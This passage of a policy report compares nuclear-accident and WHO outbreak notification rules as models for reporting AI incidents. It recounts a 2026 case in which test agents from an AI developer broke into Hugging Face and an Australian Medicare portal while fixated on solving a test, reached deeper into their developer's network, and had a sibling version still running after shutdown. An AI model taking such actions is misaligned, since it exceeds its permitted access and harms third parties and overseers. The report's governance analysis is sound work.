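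But a report filed on time under either law would have gone only to the European Commission or California's emergency office, as these accounts describe the duties. The Commission at least acts for 27 countries, but California's office has no duty to tell the Australian government when a Californian company's agent breaks into an Australian portal. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors expect, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government passes its own law, a company with an incident in ten countries will have to work out whether and where to report in each one while the incident is going on.

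### Containment without a treaty

A good reply to all this is that the companies dealt with the break-ins themselves and no treaty was needed. In its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems before OpenAI made contact. OpenAI then ended the test, cut the agents' access and locked the model away. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and established in less than a day that they were investigating the same attack. Consultation between foreign ministries would hardly have been faster, and it might have slowed the engineers down by requiring them to brief officials.

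For the attack on Hugging Face this is mostly right, with two qualifications. First, Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems but couldn't switch them off, and on 19 July agents were still gaining deeper access to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI stopped the model on 25 July, and four days later found another version from the same family still running. Second, the agents' aim was quite limited. OpenAI describes them as fixated on solving the test, and after breaking in they did not try to wreck Hugging Face or hold it to ransom. An agent with a more destructive aim could have done lasting damage between 11 and 13 July, while its developer was still unaware of the attack.

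The reply works less well for Medicare. The agent had kept no access to the portal, so in a sense OpenAI had nothing left to contain. But the weakness that let the agent in stayed open to anyone who found it for 88 days, until Services Australia took the portal offline. OpenAI knew about it for the last 34 of those days. A company can fully contain its own model and still leave a foreign government exposed, because only the government can repair its systems, and it can't start until somebody tells it what is wrong.

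Even so, most of the remedy would be domestic. Australia could require AI companies to report such breaches to an office staffed day and night, and OpenAI, which has a team in the country, would have little excuse for not complying. That could have eliminated most of the 29-day delay and the day and a half in the inbox, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked. An international arrangement would help more when the company has no staff in the affected country or another government hears of the incident first.

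The claim that companies contain their own incidents also rests on incidents they have found and chosen to reveal. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman sponsoring legislation on the subject, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't know for sure, because reporting is still voluntary. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its old records for similar cases. At the Australian hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if his company had not sent the email.

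## Nuclear accidents and the duty to notify other states

At 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government told no other country. Unlike the Medicare breach, the accident could not stay hidden for long, because the wind carried radioactive material over other countries' measuring stations. Five months later, states adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. Their quick adoption is the best counterexample to the claim that treaties are always slow, although the treaties came too late for the Chernobyl emergency.

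### From the explosion to the first Soviet statement

Soviet officials knew about the accident almost at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl* quotes a safety official as saying that members of his committee were on their way within three hours and investigators reached the plant the same afternoon.

Sweden noticed the radiation on the morning of Monday 28 April, when a worker with radioactive clothes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*). The plant sent 600 people away, or about 800 according to Kyiv Post. Its managers first suspected their own reactors. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, staff checked inside the chimney, and Swedish experts did not rule out Forsmark as the source until about 15.30.

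Sweden could work out much about the Chernobyl accident without information from Moscow. Jensen and Lindhe explain in *Monitoring the fallout* that early measurements pointed to a reactor accident and ruled out a bomb. The Swedish weather service calculated every day where the country's air had come from, and that morning it traced the air back to Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Suspicion first fell on Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl. Sweden also had about 25 radiation monitoring stations, set up at the end of the 1950s to track fallout from weapons tests.

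The Swedish embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it. According to Kyiv Post, a second attempt that afternoon also failed to get confirmation. WISE reports that Radio Moscow broadcast a statement from Tass, the state news agency, at 20.00. If that is Moscow time, the broadcast came just under 67 hours after the explosion. The statement confirmed that a reactor was damaged and that the government had set up a commission. The version Christensen quotes gave no radiation measurements or forecast, but it mentioned 2,300 accidents and faults at American plants.

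Accounts differ on when the IAEA learned of the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that an agency spokesman gave the date as 29 April, while the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee insisted that he had notified the agency as soon as he knew.

Very little of the Soviet delay was due to detection. Moscow knew about the accident on the first day, unlike OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, but kept quiet until Sweden had the evidence. Other countries were also slow to share what they knew. A Swedish official told Christensen that Finland had found even higher concentrations of radioactive material on Sunday, a day before the alarm at Forsmark.

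### Two treaties in five months

The Early Notification Convention requires a state to warn others of an accident. The Assistance Convention sets the terms for a state to request and receive help. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), and the last two come from the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

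| Date (1986) | Step | Days after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | The IAEA's Board of Governors asks for two draft treaties | 25 |
| 21 July | Experts from 62 states begin work in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August | The experts approve both drafts by consensus | 111 |
| 22 September | The Board sends the drafts to the General Conference, where all members sit | 149 |
| 26 September | The General Conference has adopted both treaties; signing begins | 153 |
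| 27 October | The Early Notification Convention enters into force | 184 |

The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), has the same adoption and signing dates as the first and entered into force in February 1987.

The drafters made the Early Notification Convention easy to join. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and a state could consent by signing, without ratifying later. Several states did so on the first day. About 60 had signed the conventions by the time the IAEA's head addressed the General Assembly that autumn, according to the United Nations record. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, is still not in force more than two years after its adoption.

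Much of the treaties' text also existed already. In 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone, according to a 1985 report by GAO, the US government's audit office. The agency then had experts write *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). When the Board ordered the treaties in May 1986, it told the drafters to take both into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). A comparison of the 1985 guidelines with the Early Notification Convention shows that the negotiators kept much of the earlier text.

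| Subject | 1985 guidelines | 1986 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same wording, with a list of facilities and activities |
| Link to the plant's own alarm | Notify the neighbour when the plant alerts outside authorities and its emergency zone crosses the border | None |
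| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day; frequent tests of the lines | Available continuously; no tests |
| Facts to report | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, measurements, protective measures | Almost the same list, plus the known or assumed cause |
| Exercises | Joint plans, tested by exercises | None |

The negotiators kept the definitions and dropped most of the joint planning. Argentina's expert complained at the final meeting that the draft did not reflect all the 1985 recommendations. Iran's expert wanted the treaty at least to mention advance planning between neighbours, but withdrew the idea when the American expert objected.

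The Assistance Convention also followed the 1984 guidelines. It lets the state that requests help direct that help within its own territory, and it covers costs, legal liability and the immunities of foreign staff. Luxembourg's expert doubted that his government would sign, because a state that had caused an accident could help a victim state and then bill it.

Prepared text alone had achieved very little before the Chernobyl accident. The 1985 guidelines were over a year old when the reactor exploded, and Soviet experts had taken part in the meetings that produced them. But the guidelines were only non-binding advice for neighbouring states that wanted to make their own agreements. The American expert recalled that his government had proposed such conventions in 1981, but other states had not been ready. After Chernobyl, governments wanted the conventions, and the guidelines saved them a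 good deal of drafting.

### Which accidents states must report

The duty to notify other states under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear material and several uses of radioactive isotopes, including in satellites. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The duty falls on the state with jurisdiction, so it also covers accidents involving private operators.

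A state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. The first message gives the nature, time and location of the accident. The state must then "promptly" send whatever further details it has, so it need not wait until it knows the cause. The IAEA passes the warning on to its members and to all parties to the convention. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps the list.

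The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify. It gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or give orders. The Convention can shorten the delay in notification, but each government must still decide how to respond.

The weakest part of the treaty is its test for when a state must notify others. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happens decides whether the release matters for safety and whether it could reach another country. Switzerland had proposed a more objective test, under which a state should notify others whenever it takes measures to protect its own population from radiation. Italy's expert rejected the final wording outright. The Dutch expert accepted it on the understanding that any accident serious enough for large protective measures outside the plant would automatically require notification, but nobody wrote that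 into the treaty.

A dispute over nuclear weapons nearly prevented agreement. Most states wanted the duty to cover every nuclear accident, whatever its source. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The chairman found a compromise that morning, which became Article 3. The binding duty still covered military reactors, but states "may notify" others of accidents involving weapons and weapons tests. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts all indicated that their governments would report such accidents anyway. India's expert argued that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, a duty to report accidents would be almost no burden to them.

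The exclusion helped negotiators reach consensus in four weeks, and negotiators on AI may well face the same trade-off. States have already excluded military matters from the work of the United Nations' AI panel.

### Contact points, alerts and exercises

The IAEA built most of the working system later. Since 2005 it has run an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which takes calls at any hour. Governments name a warning point that must always answer, and separate authorities that can confirm the facts. They exchange standard forms on a protected website launched in 2011, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. States can also register teams and equipment in advance for use abroad.

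The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, is a common way to describe the severity of an event. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale is used for public communication and doesn't trigger an emergency response, since a reliable rating can take time. According to Mengesha, governments avoid arguing about definitions during a crisis because they share the IAEA's vocabulary.

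The negotiators left exercises out of the Convention, but exercises later became routine under the name ConvEx. The simplest drills check whether contact points reply. Others cover single tasks, such as filling in the forms or arranging help. Every few years a country hosts a full-scale exercise simulating a severe accident, as Hungary did in 2017 and the United Arab Emirates in 2021.

### Fukushima: a fast warning and a slow assessment

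On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors later melted down. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency within about six hours of the earthquake, before the first large releases. This was much faster than the notification after Chernobyl, but comparing the two cases doesn't clearly show whether the treaty made the difference. Japan was an open country with international television crews on its coast, and it could hardly have hidden the accident even if it had wanted to.

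Governments took much longer to agree on how severe the Fukushima accident was. Japan provisionally rated it at level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Meanwhile, governments made their own judgements. Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, but the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. The IAEA mostly passed on what Japan told it, and many members wanted an independent assessment. That September they widened the agency's role to include analysing accidents and forecasting how they might develop.

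Notification also faltered after the first alarm. On 4 April, the plant's operator began releasing thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea. South Korea complained that nobody had warned it properly, and the Japanese government later accepted that it had not informed its neighbours well enough. Having a system for sending the first alert evidently doesn't guarantee that governments will warn each other in time about later decisions.

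### The ruthenium cloud that nobody claimed

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. The highest readings, in Romania, were between 0.1 and 0.2 becquerels per cubic metre of air. For comparison, Jensen and Lindhe give a concentration of about 10 for iodine-131 in Stockholm after Chernobyl, though the two substances affect the body differently. The European authorities agreed that the ruthenium posed no danger to people in their countries.

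The IAEA asked European governments whether they knew of an event that could explain the readings, and none did. In November, France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, used weather data to place the source between the Volga and the Urals. It estimated a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels. Russia's weather service then reported ruthenium at nearly a thousand times the previous month's level in Argayash, a settlement near the Mayak nuclear complex. Rosatom, the state company that runs Mayak, denied any accident there. A commission with Russian and foreign experts did not establish a source. In 2019, Olivier Masson of IRSN and dozens of other scientists concluded that Mayak was the most likely source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

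If they are right, Russia stayed silent even though it had a binding duty to notify to consider and a contact point to use, and it had a strong reason to do so. The Soviet Union had joined the Convention in 1986, when it was trying to repair its reputation, but by 2017 Russia's relations with most of Europe were hostile. The Convention failed something close to the test set out earlier, which was whether a framework still works when one member later has a motive to ignore it.

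Russia could still have argued that it broke no rule, because the loophole that the Swiss and Dutch experts described in 1986 remained in 2017. The levels abroad were harmless, so the release arguably had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. However, IRSN judged that an accident of that size in France would have required protective measures for a few kilometres around the site. Such measures would have triggered the duty to notify under the Swiss proposal, and might have done so on the Dutch reading.

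### What carries over to AI

At the special session in 1986, Belgium's delegate suggested using the conventions as a model for other sectors that threatened the environment, such as the chemical industry, according to the IAEA's record. For AI, the easiest parts to copy are the contact point and the rule that a state reports only what it knows so far. A contact point would have kept OpenAI's warning about Medicare from sitting unread in an inbox. The old guidelines also support Wilkinson and colleagues' proposal that states draft treaty texts for AI before a crisis.

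The source of an AI incident is much harder to detect from abroad than that of a nuclear accident. Swedish scientists could tell from the radioactive material on the ground that it came from a reactor and not a bomb, and they used the wind direction to work out where to look. The victim of an AI agent may see only traffic from a rented server in a third country, and an attacker can delete or forge the records. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI got in touch. AI incidents may therefore often resemble the ruthenium case, with clear evidence of harm but no admitted source, except that investigators may not even have a map of the likely area.

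A reactor also has a known location, a licensed operator and a regulator. A government will almost certainly hear about a major accident at its own plant, so it makes sense to put the duty to notify on the state. With AI, a company may know about an emergency weeks before its government does, and copied model weights may have no responsible operator. An AI convention would therefore also need to oblige companies to tell their governments at once. In one respect, an AI emergency is easier to contain than a radioactive cloud, because a company can close an account within minutes.

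The severity of AI incidents is also hard to classify. Mengesha notes that AI harms lack the clear categories of nuclear incidents, and a cyberattack may turn into a biosafety problem. States could spend years on an AI version of the seven-level nuclear scale and still disagree about the first real case. They might do better to revive the Swiss idea and tie the duty to notify to a visible government action. For example, a government that took a public service offline because an AI agent had broken into it would have to notify the others. Under such a rule, other governments would have heard about the Medicare breach before they signed the joint statement on AI with Australia.

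## Disease outbreaks and the World Health Organization's emergency powers

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international emergency without a vote by member states. Neither the head of the IAEA nor any body that deals with AI has a comparable power. WHO's rules also contain a written trigger and require every state to keep a contact point open day and night. But the rules give WHO no way to make governments act once an emergency is declared, so the outbreaks since 2009 are a good test of how much a trigger and a declaration achieve by themselves.

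### How SARS changed the rules

Until 2005, WHO's International Health Regulations applied to only a few diseases. They covered six in 1969 and later only three (cholera, yellow fever and plague), according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a notice from WHO's regional office for the Americas. A government that found a new disease had no duty under the Regulations to tell anyone. WHO's members called for wider rules in 1995 but still hadn't agreed on any by 2003.

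SARS, a severe and previously unknown respiratory disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, after rumours of it had reached WHO's staff. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. It later advised travellers to avoid several places, including Hong Kong and Toronto, although no rule clearly gave it that role. By July 2003, when the outbreak ended, about 8,100 people had caught the disease and 774 had died.

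States then agreed on the revised text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), on 23 May 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Agreement came 22 months after the outbreak ended, compared with five months after Chernobyl for the nuclear conventions. But the health rules required more of states, including that they report dangers nobody has yet identified.

### From a local report to a declaration

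WHO calls each state's contact point a focal point and keeps matching offices of its own. When an urgent report arrives from a clinic or a province, the national authorities must be able to assess it within 48 hours. They use the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
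4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, a deadline that WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* also gives. Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and any new subtype of human influenza require notification regardless of the answers. For everything else, the state doesn't need to know the cause. A cluster of unexplained deaths near a border could qualify, which makes the test attractive to people designing triggers for AI incidents.

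The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only when the assessment is finished, so a slow assessment delays everything after it. The 48-hour limit on assessment is in Annex 1, among the capacities that states must build, rather than in Article 6, which contains the duty to notify. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding it to Article 6, according to a compilation published by WHO (2023), but the article that states adopted a year later doesn't include it. Officials can also lose time getting clearance. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point seeks approval from the health ministry before notifying WHO of a disease on the mandatory list, though it must still meet the 24-hour limit.

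WHO can ask a state to verify unofficial reports, such as news stories and doctors' messages, without waiting for the government to come forward. The state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Since 2025, the wording in the Regulations has been that WHO "should" do so when the risk is large enough, rather than "may". Under a rule like this, the Soviet Union would have found it harder to stay silent after Chernobyl.

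To declare an emergency, the Director-General must find that the event is extraordinary, that it endangers other states through international spread, and that it may require a coordinated response. The affected state has a right to be heard, and the state and the Director-General have 48 hours to reach a consensus, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reprints the amended articles. If they agree, the Director-General can declare the emergency and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they don't, the committee gives its view on the declaration before the Director-General decides. The state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement.

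The Director-General makes the final decision in either case. In July 2022, nine of the fifteen members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus made one anyway.

### What a declaration compels

A declaration compels governments to do very little. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which can cover anything from airport screening to cargo handling. But the Regulations, as set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), define these as "non-binding advice". The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A government that closes its border against WHO's advice has to report the measure within 48 hours and explain the health reasons for it. WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't reopen the border or fine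 anyone.

A declaration has some legal effects. It allows WHO to share information that the affected state gave in confidence. Under the amended rules, it also requires WHO to work on getting vaccines, tests and treatments to the countries that need them. States must help each other and WHO, but only on request and "subject to applicable law and available resources". A declaration brings no automatic funding. WHO has a contingency fund for the first days of an emergency, but governments and donors have to provide the rest.

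### Four declarations compared

The table lists the dates for three well-known emergencies and for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026. For the 2026 outbreak, WHO (2026) gives the date of the first known case, and WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) gives the date of the first alert.

| | H1N1 influenza | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Ebola in the DRC and Uganda |
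|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases | March 2009 | December 2013 | December 2019 | 24 April 2026 |
| Notification or first alert to WHO | 18 April 2009 (from the United States) | 23 March 2014 (from Guinea) | 31 December 2019 (online reports); China replied on 3 January | 5 May 2026 |
| Committee meetings | 25 April | 6–7 August | 22–23 and 30 January | 19 May |
| Declaration | 25 April 2009 | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 | 17 May 2026 |
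| Days from alert to declaration | 7 | 138 | 30 | 12 |

WHO was quick in 2009 partly because new influenza subtypes are on the list of diseases that countries must always report to it, so nobody had to debate the four questions used to assess other events. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. Governments had bought vaccines they didn't need, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. WHO's leaders had good reason to remember that criticism when the next large outbreak began.

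### Why Ebola waited until August 2014

A lack of information doesn't explain the 138 days before the Ebola declaration. Guinea had confirmed the virus in March, after it had probably been spreading for about three months. At first, many experts expected the outbreak to behave like earlier ones, which had mostly struck remote areas and died out within a few months. New cases in Guinea did fall for a while in the spring. But by 21 June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was saying publicly that the epidemic was out of control.

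WHO's senior staff discussed a declaration in early June but held back because they expected other countries to respond by isolating the affected countries. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show they also worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. According to one memo, even convening the committee "could be seen as a hostile act".

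They were at least partly right about the reaction. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking reported in 2015 that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO hadn't asked for. But the panel judged the delay unjustifiable. By the time the committee first met, 17 days had passed since an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, and about 1,700 people were known or thought to have caught the disease. Major outside help took longer. The United States announced a military deployment on 16 September, 39 days after the declaration, and the UN set up an emergency mission three days later.

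### The split committee of January 2020

WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from online reports on 31 December 2019. The 2005 International Health Regulations were meant to let it act on such unofficial sources. WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

When the Emergency Committee met on 22 January, its members were almost evenly split. The virus was passing between people in China, but only a handful of cases had appeared abroad, and nobody had shown that it was spreading there. Several members thought it was too early to call this an international emergency, and they complained that the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The Director-General asked them to meet again the next day, when Wuhan went into lockdown, but they still couldn't agree. A week later, with the virus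 in 18 other countries and passing between people in some of them, the committee supported declaring an emergency, and the Director-General did so.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, requested by WHO's members and led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. But on the panel's evidence, an earlier declaration would have mattered only if governments had responded to it.

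### The lost month

When WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, fewer than a hundred cases were known outside China. WHO advised all countries to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts. The panel found that most governments instead waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a "lost month". Many acted forcefully only when their own hospitals were filling up. On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, having by then counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the Regulations then, but it drew more attention from presidents and finance ministers than the formal declaration had.

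Some governments did move quickly in February, though often with measures WHO had advised against. By the end of the month, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, such as refusing entry to travellers from China. A border closure is easy to announce and mainly burdens foreigners, whereas buying protective equipment and hiring contact tracers means spending money at home on a threat that voters can't see yet.

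The countries that used the time well had mostly begun to act before WHO declared an emergency. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, three days before the declaration, and approved a first test on 4 February. South Korea had been through a deadly outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. Taiwan, which isn't a member of WHO, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. Recent experience of an outbreak and a laboratory system ready for use seem to have mattered more than WHO's declaration.

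The trigger succeeded in putting the same warning in front of every government on the same day, and after that no health minister could claim ignorance. But the warning may have carried less weight because of how WHO had used such warnings before. COVID-19 was the sixth international emergency since 2009, and most people in rich countries had never noticed some of the earlier ones. One of these, for polio, had been in force for nearly six years.

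### A fast declaration in 2026

The Ebola outbreak in the DRC is an even better test, because this time WHO hardly hesitated. Laboratory tests confirmed the virus on 15 May 2026. Two days later, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, Tedros declared an emergency. He said that no Director-General had ever done so before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The rules had allowed it since 2005 whenever the affected states agreed. The committee met on 19 May and supported the decision, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

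The declaration also came much earlier in the outbreak than the one in 2014. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the DRC the day before. It says the real outbreak was probably much larger and advises other countries not to close their borders.

Six months later, the outbreak was the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history. Yeni Safak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026) reports that the DRC had counted 12,021 cases and 5,904 deaths by 26 November. Infections and deaths were rising twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African outbreak, according to *Congo's Ebola outbreak is spreading and killing at a record pace* (2026).

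Some of the damage came before the declaration. Reuters' *Ebola Likely Circulating in Congo for 2 Months* (2026) reports that WHO believed the outbreak had probably begun in March. WHO also described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although its own dates put the gap at three weeks. The virus belongs to a rare species, Bundibugyo, that the GeneXpert testing platform can't detect. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compares the outbreak with five earlier ones and finds that detection was late but the early response was prompt. It adds that some critics blame weak surveillance on cuts in American aid, while others accuse WHO of sharing the first notification too slowly.

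But the response also broke down after the declaration. Less than half of the $2.9 billion that donors pledged had been paid out by mid-November. Some health workers, unpaid since August, went on strike. MSF staff described ambulances without fuel, and only 9 percent of the patients they treated in Ituri province were known contacts of earlier cases, according to Reuters' *Congo Ebola outbreak still out of control after six months, MSF says* (2026). So contact tracers had missed nearly all the rest. Armed groups attacked clinics and villages. One attack killed 66 civilians, and health workers lost touch with more than 1,000 contacts they were following.

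Money and staff brought some progress where they arrived. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), a joint statement by the agencies involved, reports that the number of laboratories able to test for the virus grew from two to more than two dozen, and that most of the early centres of the outbreak were under control. The agencies have an interest in showing results, but they also concede that 400 to 500 new cases were appearing every week.

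Uganda received the same declaration on the same day and contained the disease. It had recorded 20 confirmed cases by early July, 15 of them imported. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised the government for its rapid control of the virus and noted no new cases since 16 July. Uganda's task was much easier because it caught travellers arriving with the disease and had no war in the affected area. Even so, the contrast with the DRC suggests that what happens after a declaration depends on laboratories, paid staff and physical safety. The DRC lacked these, and cutting the decision delay to a couple of days didn't make up for that.

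### The amendments and the new top level

The COVID-19 pandemic led to separate negotiations to amend the Regulations and to write a new treaty. WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of their annual assembly, after talks that had come close to collapse. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

That is a respectable pace for binding rules among more than 190 states, largely because of the ratification method. A treaty usually binds only the states that ratify it, whereas changes to the Regulations bind every state that doesn't reject them within a fixed period, in this case ten months. A government that is too busy or indifferent to respond is therefore bound. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs states to ratify it, and has been waiting for enough ratifications since 2024. Even under the faster method, officials spent 110 days making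 sure that the six official language versions matched before the period for objections could begin.

The main novelty is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that is already an international emergency and that meets four further conditions, or in the first three cases is at high risk of meeting them:

- It spreads widely, to and within several states.
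- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action that involves whole governments, and not only their health ministries.

In May 2026, Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak didn't meet the definition of the new level. Declaring it would have made little legal difference, because the amended Regulations attach nearly the same duties to both levels. The new level matters mainly for the second set of negotiations.

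### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Political leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). WHO's members agreed that December to negotiate one and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, with at least half of that donated. WHO would then distribute them according to need. The agreement is meant to settle access to supplies in advance, so that poorer countries don't have to bargain for vaccines during a pandemic.

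The WHO pandemic agreement is not in force, because states left the hardest question to an annex. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return. WHO says countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Negotiators missed the May 2026 assembly deadline for a draft annex, and every member state supported more talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute that summer. Developed countries want to let users download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then hold drug companies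 to their obligations, because nobody would know which ones had used the data.

The September round also ended without consensus, and delegates still hadn't settled what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, so he may be more patient with the delay than others are. After another two weeks of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. If negotiators meet it, states will be able to start signing the treaty more than six years after their leaders called for it.

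The United States will probably not be among them. President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. His government also rejected the amendments to the Regulations. WHO lost its largest donor, and its members approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than the one first proposed. Americans are still exposed to epidemics. One of the first patients in the 2026 outbreak was an American working in the DRC, whom doctors transferred to Germany for treatment.

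### Do declarations come late because they hurt trade?

The critics have strong evidence on this point. The West African delay is the clearest case, but there was also a delay during an Ebola epidemic in the DRC. The committee on that outbreak declined to recommend a declaration at three meetings and agreed only at the fourth, in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. After the third meeting, its acting chair said that a declaration offered little to gain and possibly a lot to lose. The drafters of Annex 2 anticipated this problem, since their fourth question asks a state whether other countries are likely to penalize it by restricting travel or trade.

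A country can also be punished just for notifying WHO, before any declaration. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. This may discourage the next government that finds a new variant from reporting it.

Reformers have tried to make WHO less dependent on the affected state. The Independent Panel wanted it to publish information about outbreaks without first seeking that state's approval, and to declare emergencies as a precaution when the evidence is incomplete. The declaration of May 2026 shows how fast the existing procedure can be when the governments concerned cooperate. It is a weaker guide to cases where a government objects, because the committee must then meet before WHO can declare an emergency.

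The other remedy is to give countries money. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes that supporters of the Regulations argued for many years that poorer countries needed a fund to carry them out. The amendments created a mechanism to coordinate existing funds and seek new ones, which may help countries build laboratories. But it doesn't compensate a country for lost tourists and exports, so countries still have their main reason not to report an outbreak. A guaranteed payment to any state that reports promptly would address that reason more directly, but somebody would have to finance the payments, and the total could be very large.

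### Is one alarm too crude?

In January 2020, the committee itself objected to a single yes-or-no alarm and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as the Stocking panel had done five years earlier. With an intermediate level, members who thought the evidence was serious but incomplete could have agreed on a warning at once instead of waiting a week. In 2021, the committee reviewing the Regulations suggested a separate notice for events that need urgent action but don't yet meet the test for an emergency. The United States also proposed an intermediate alert during the talks on the amendments.

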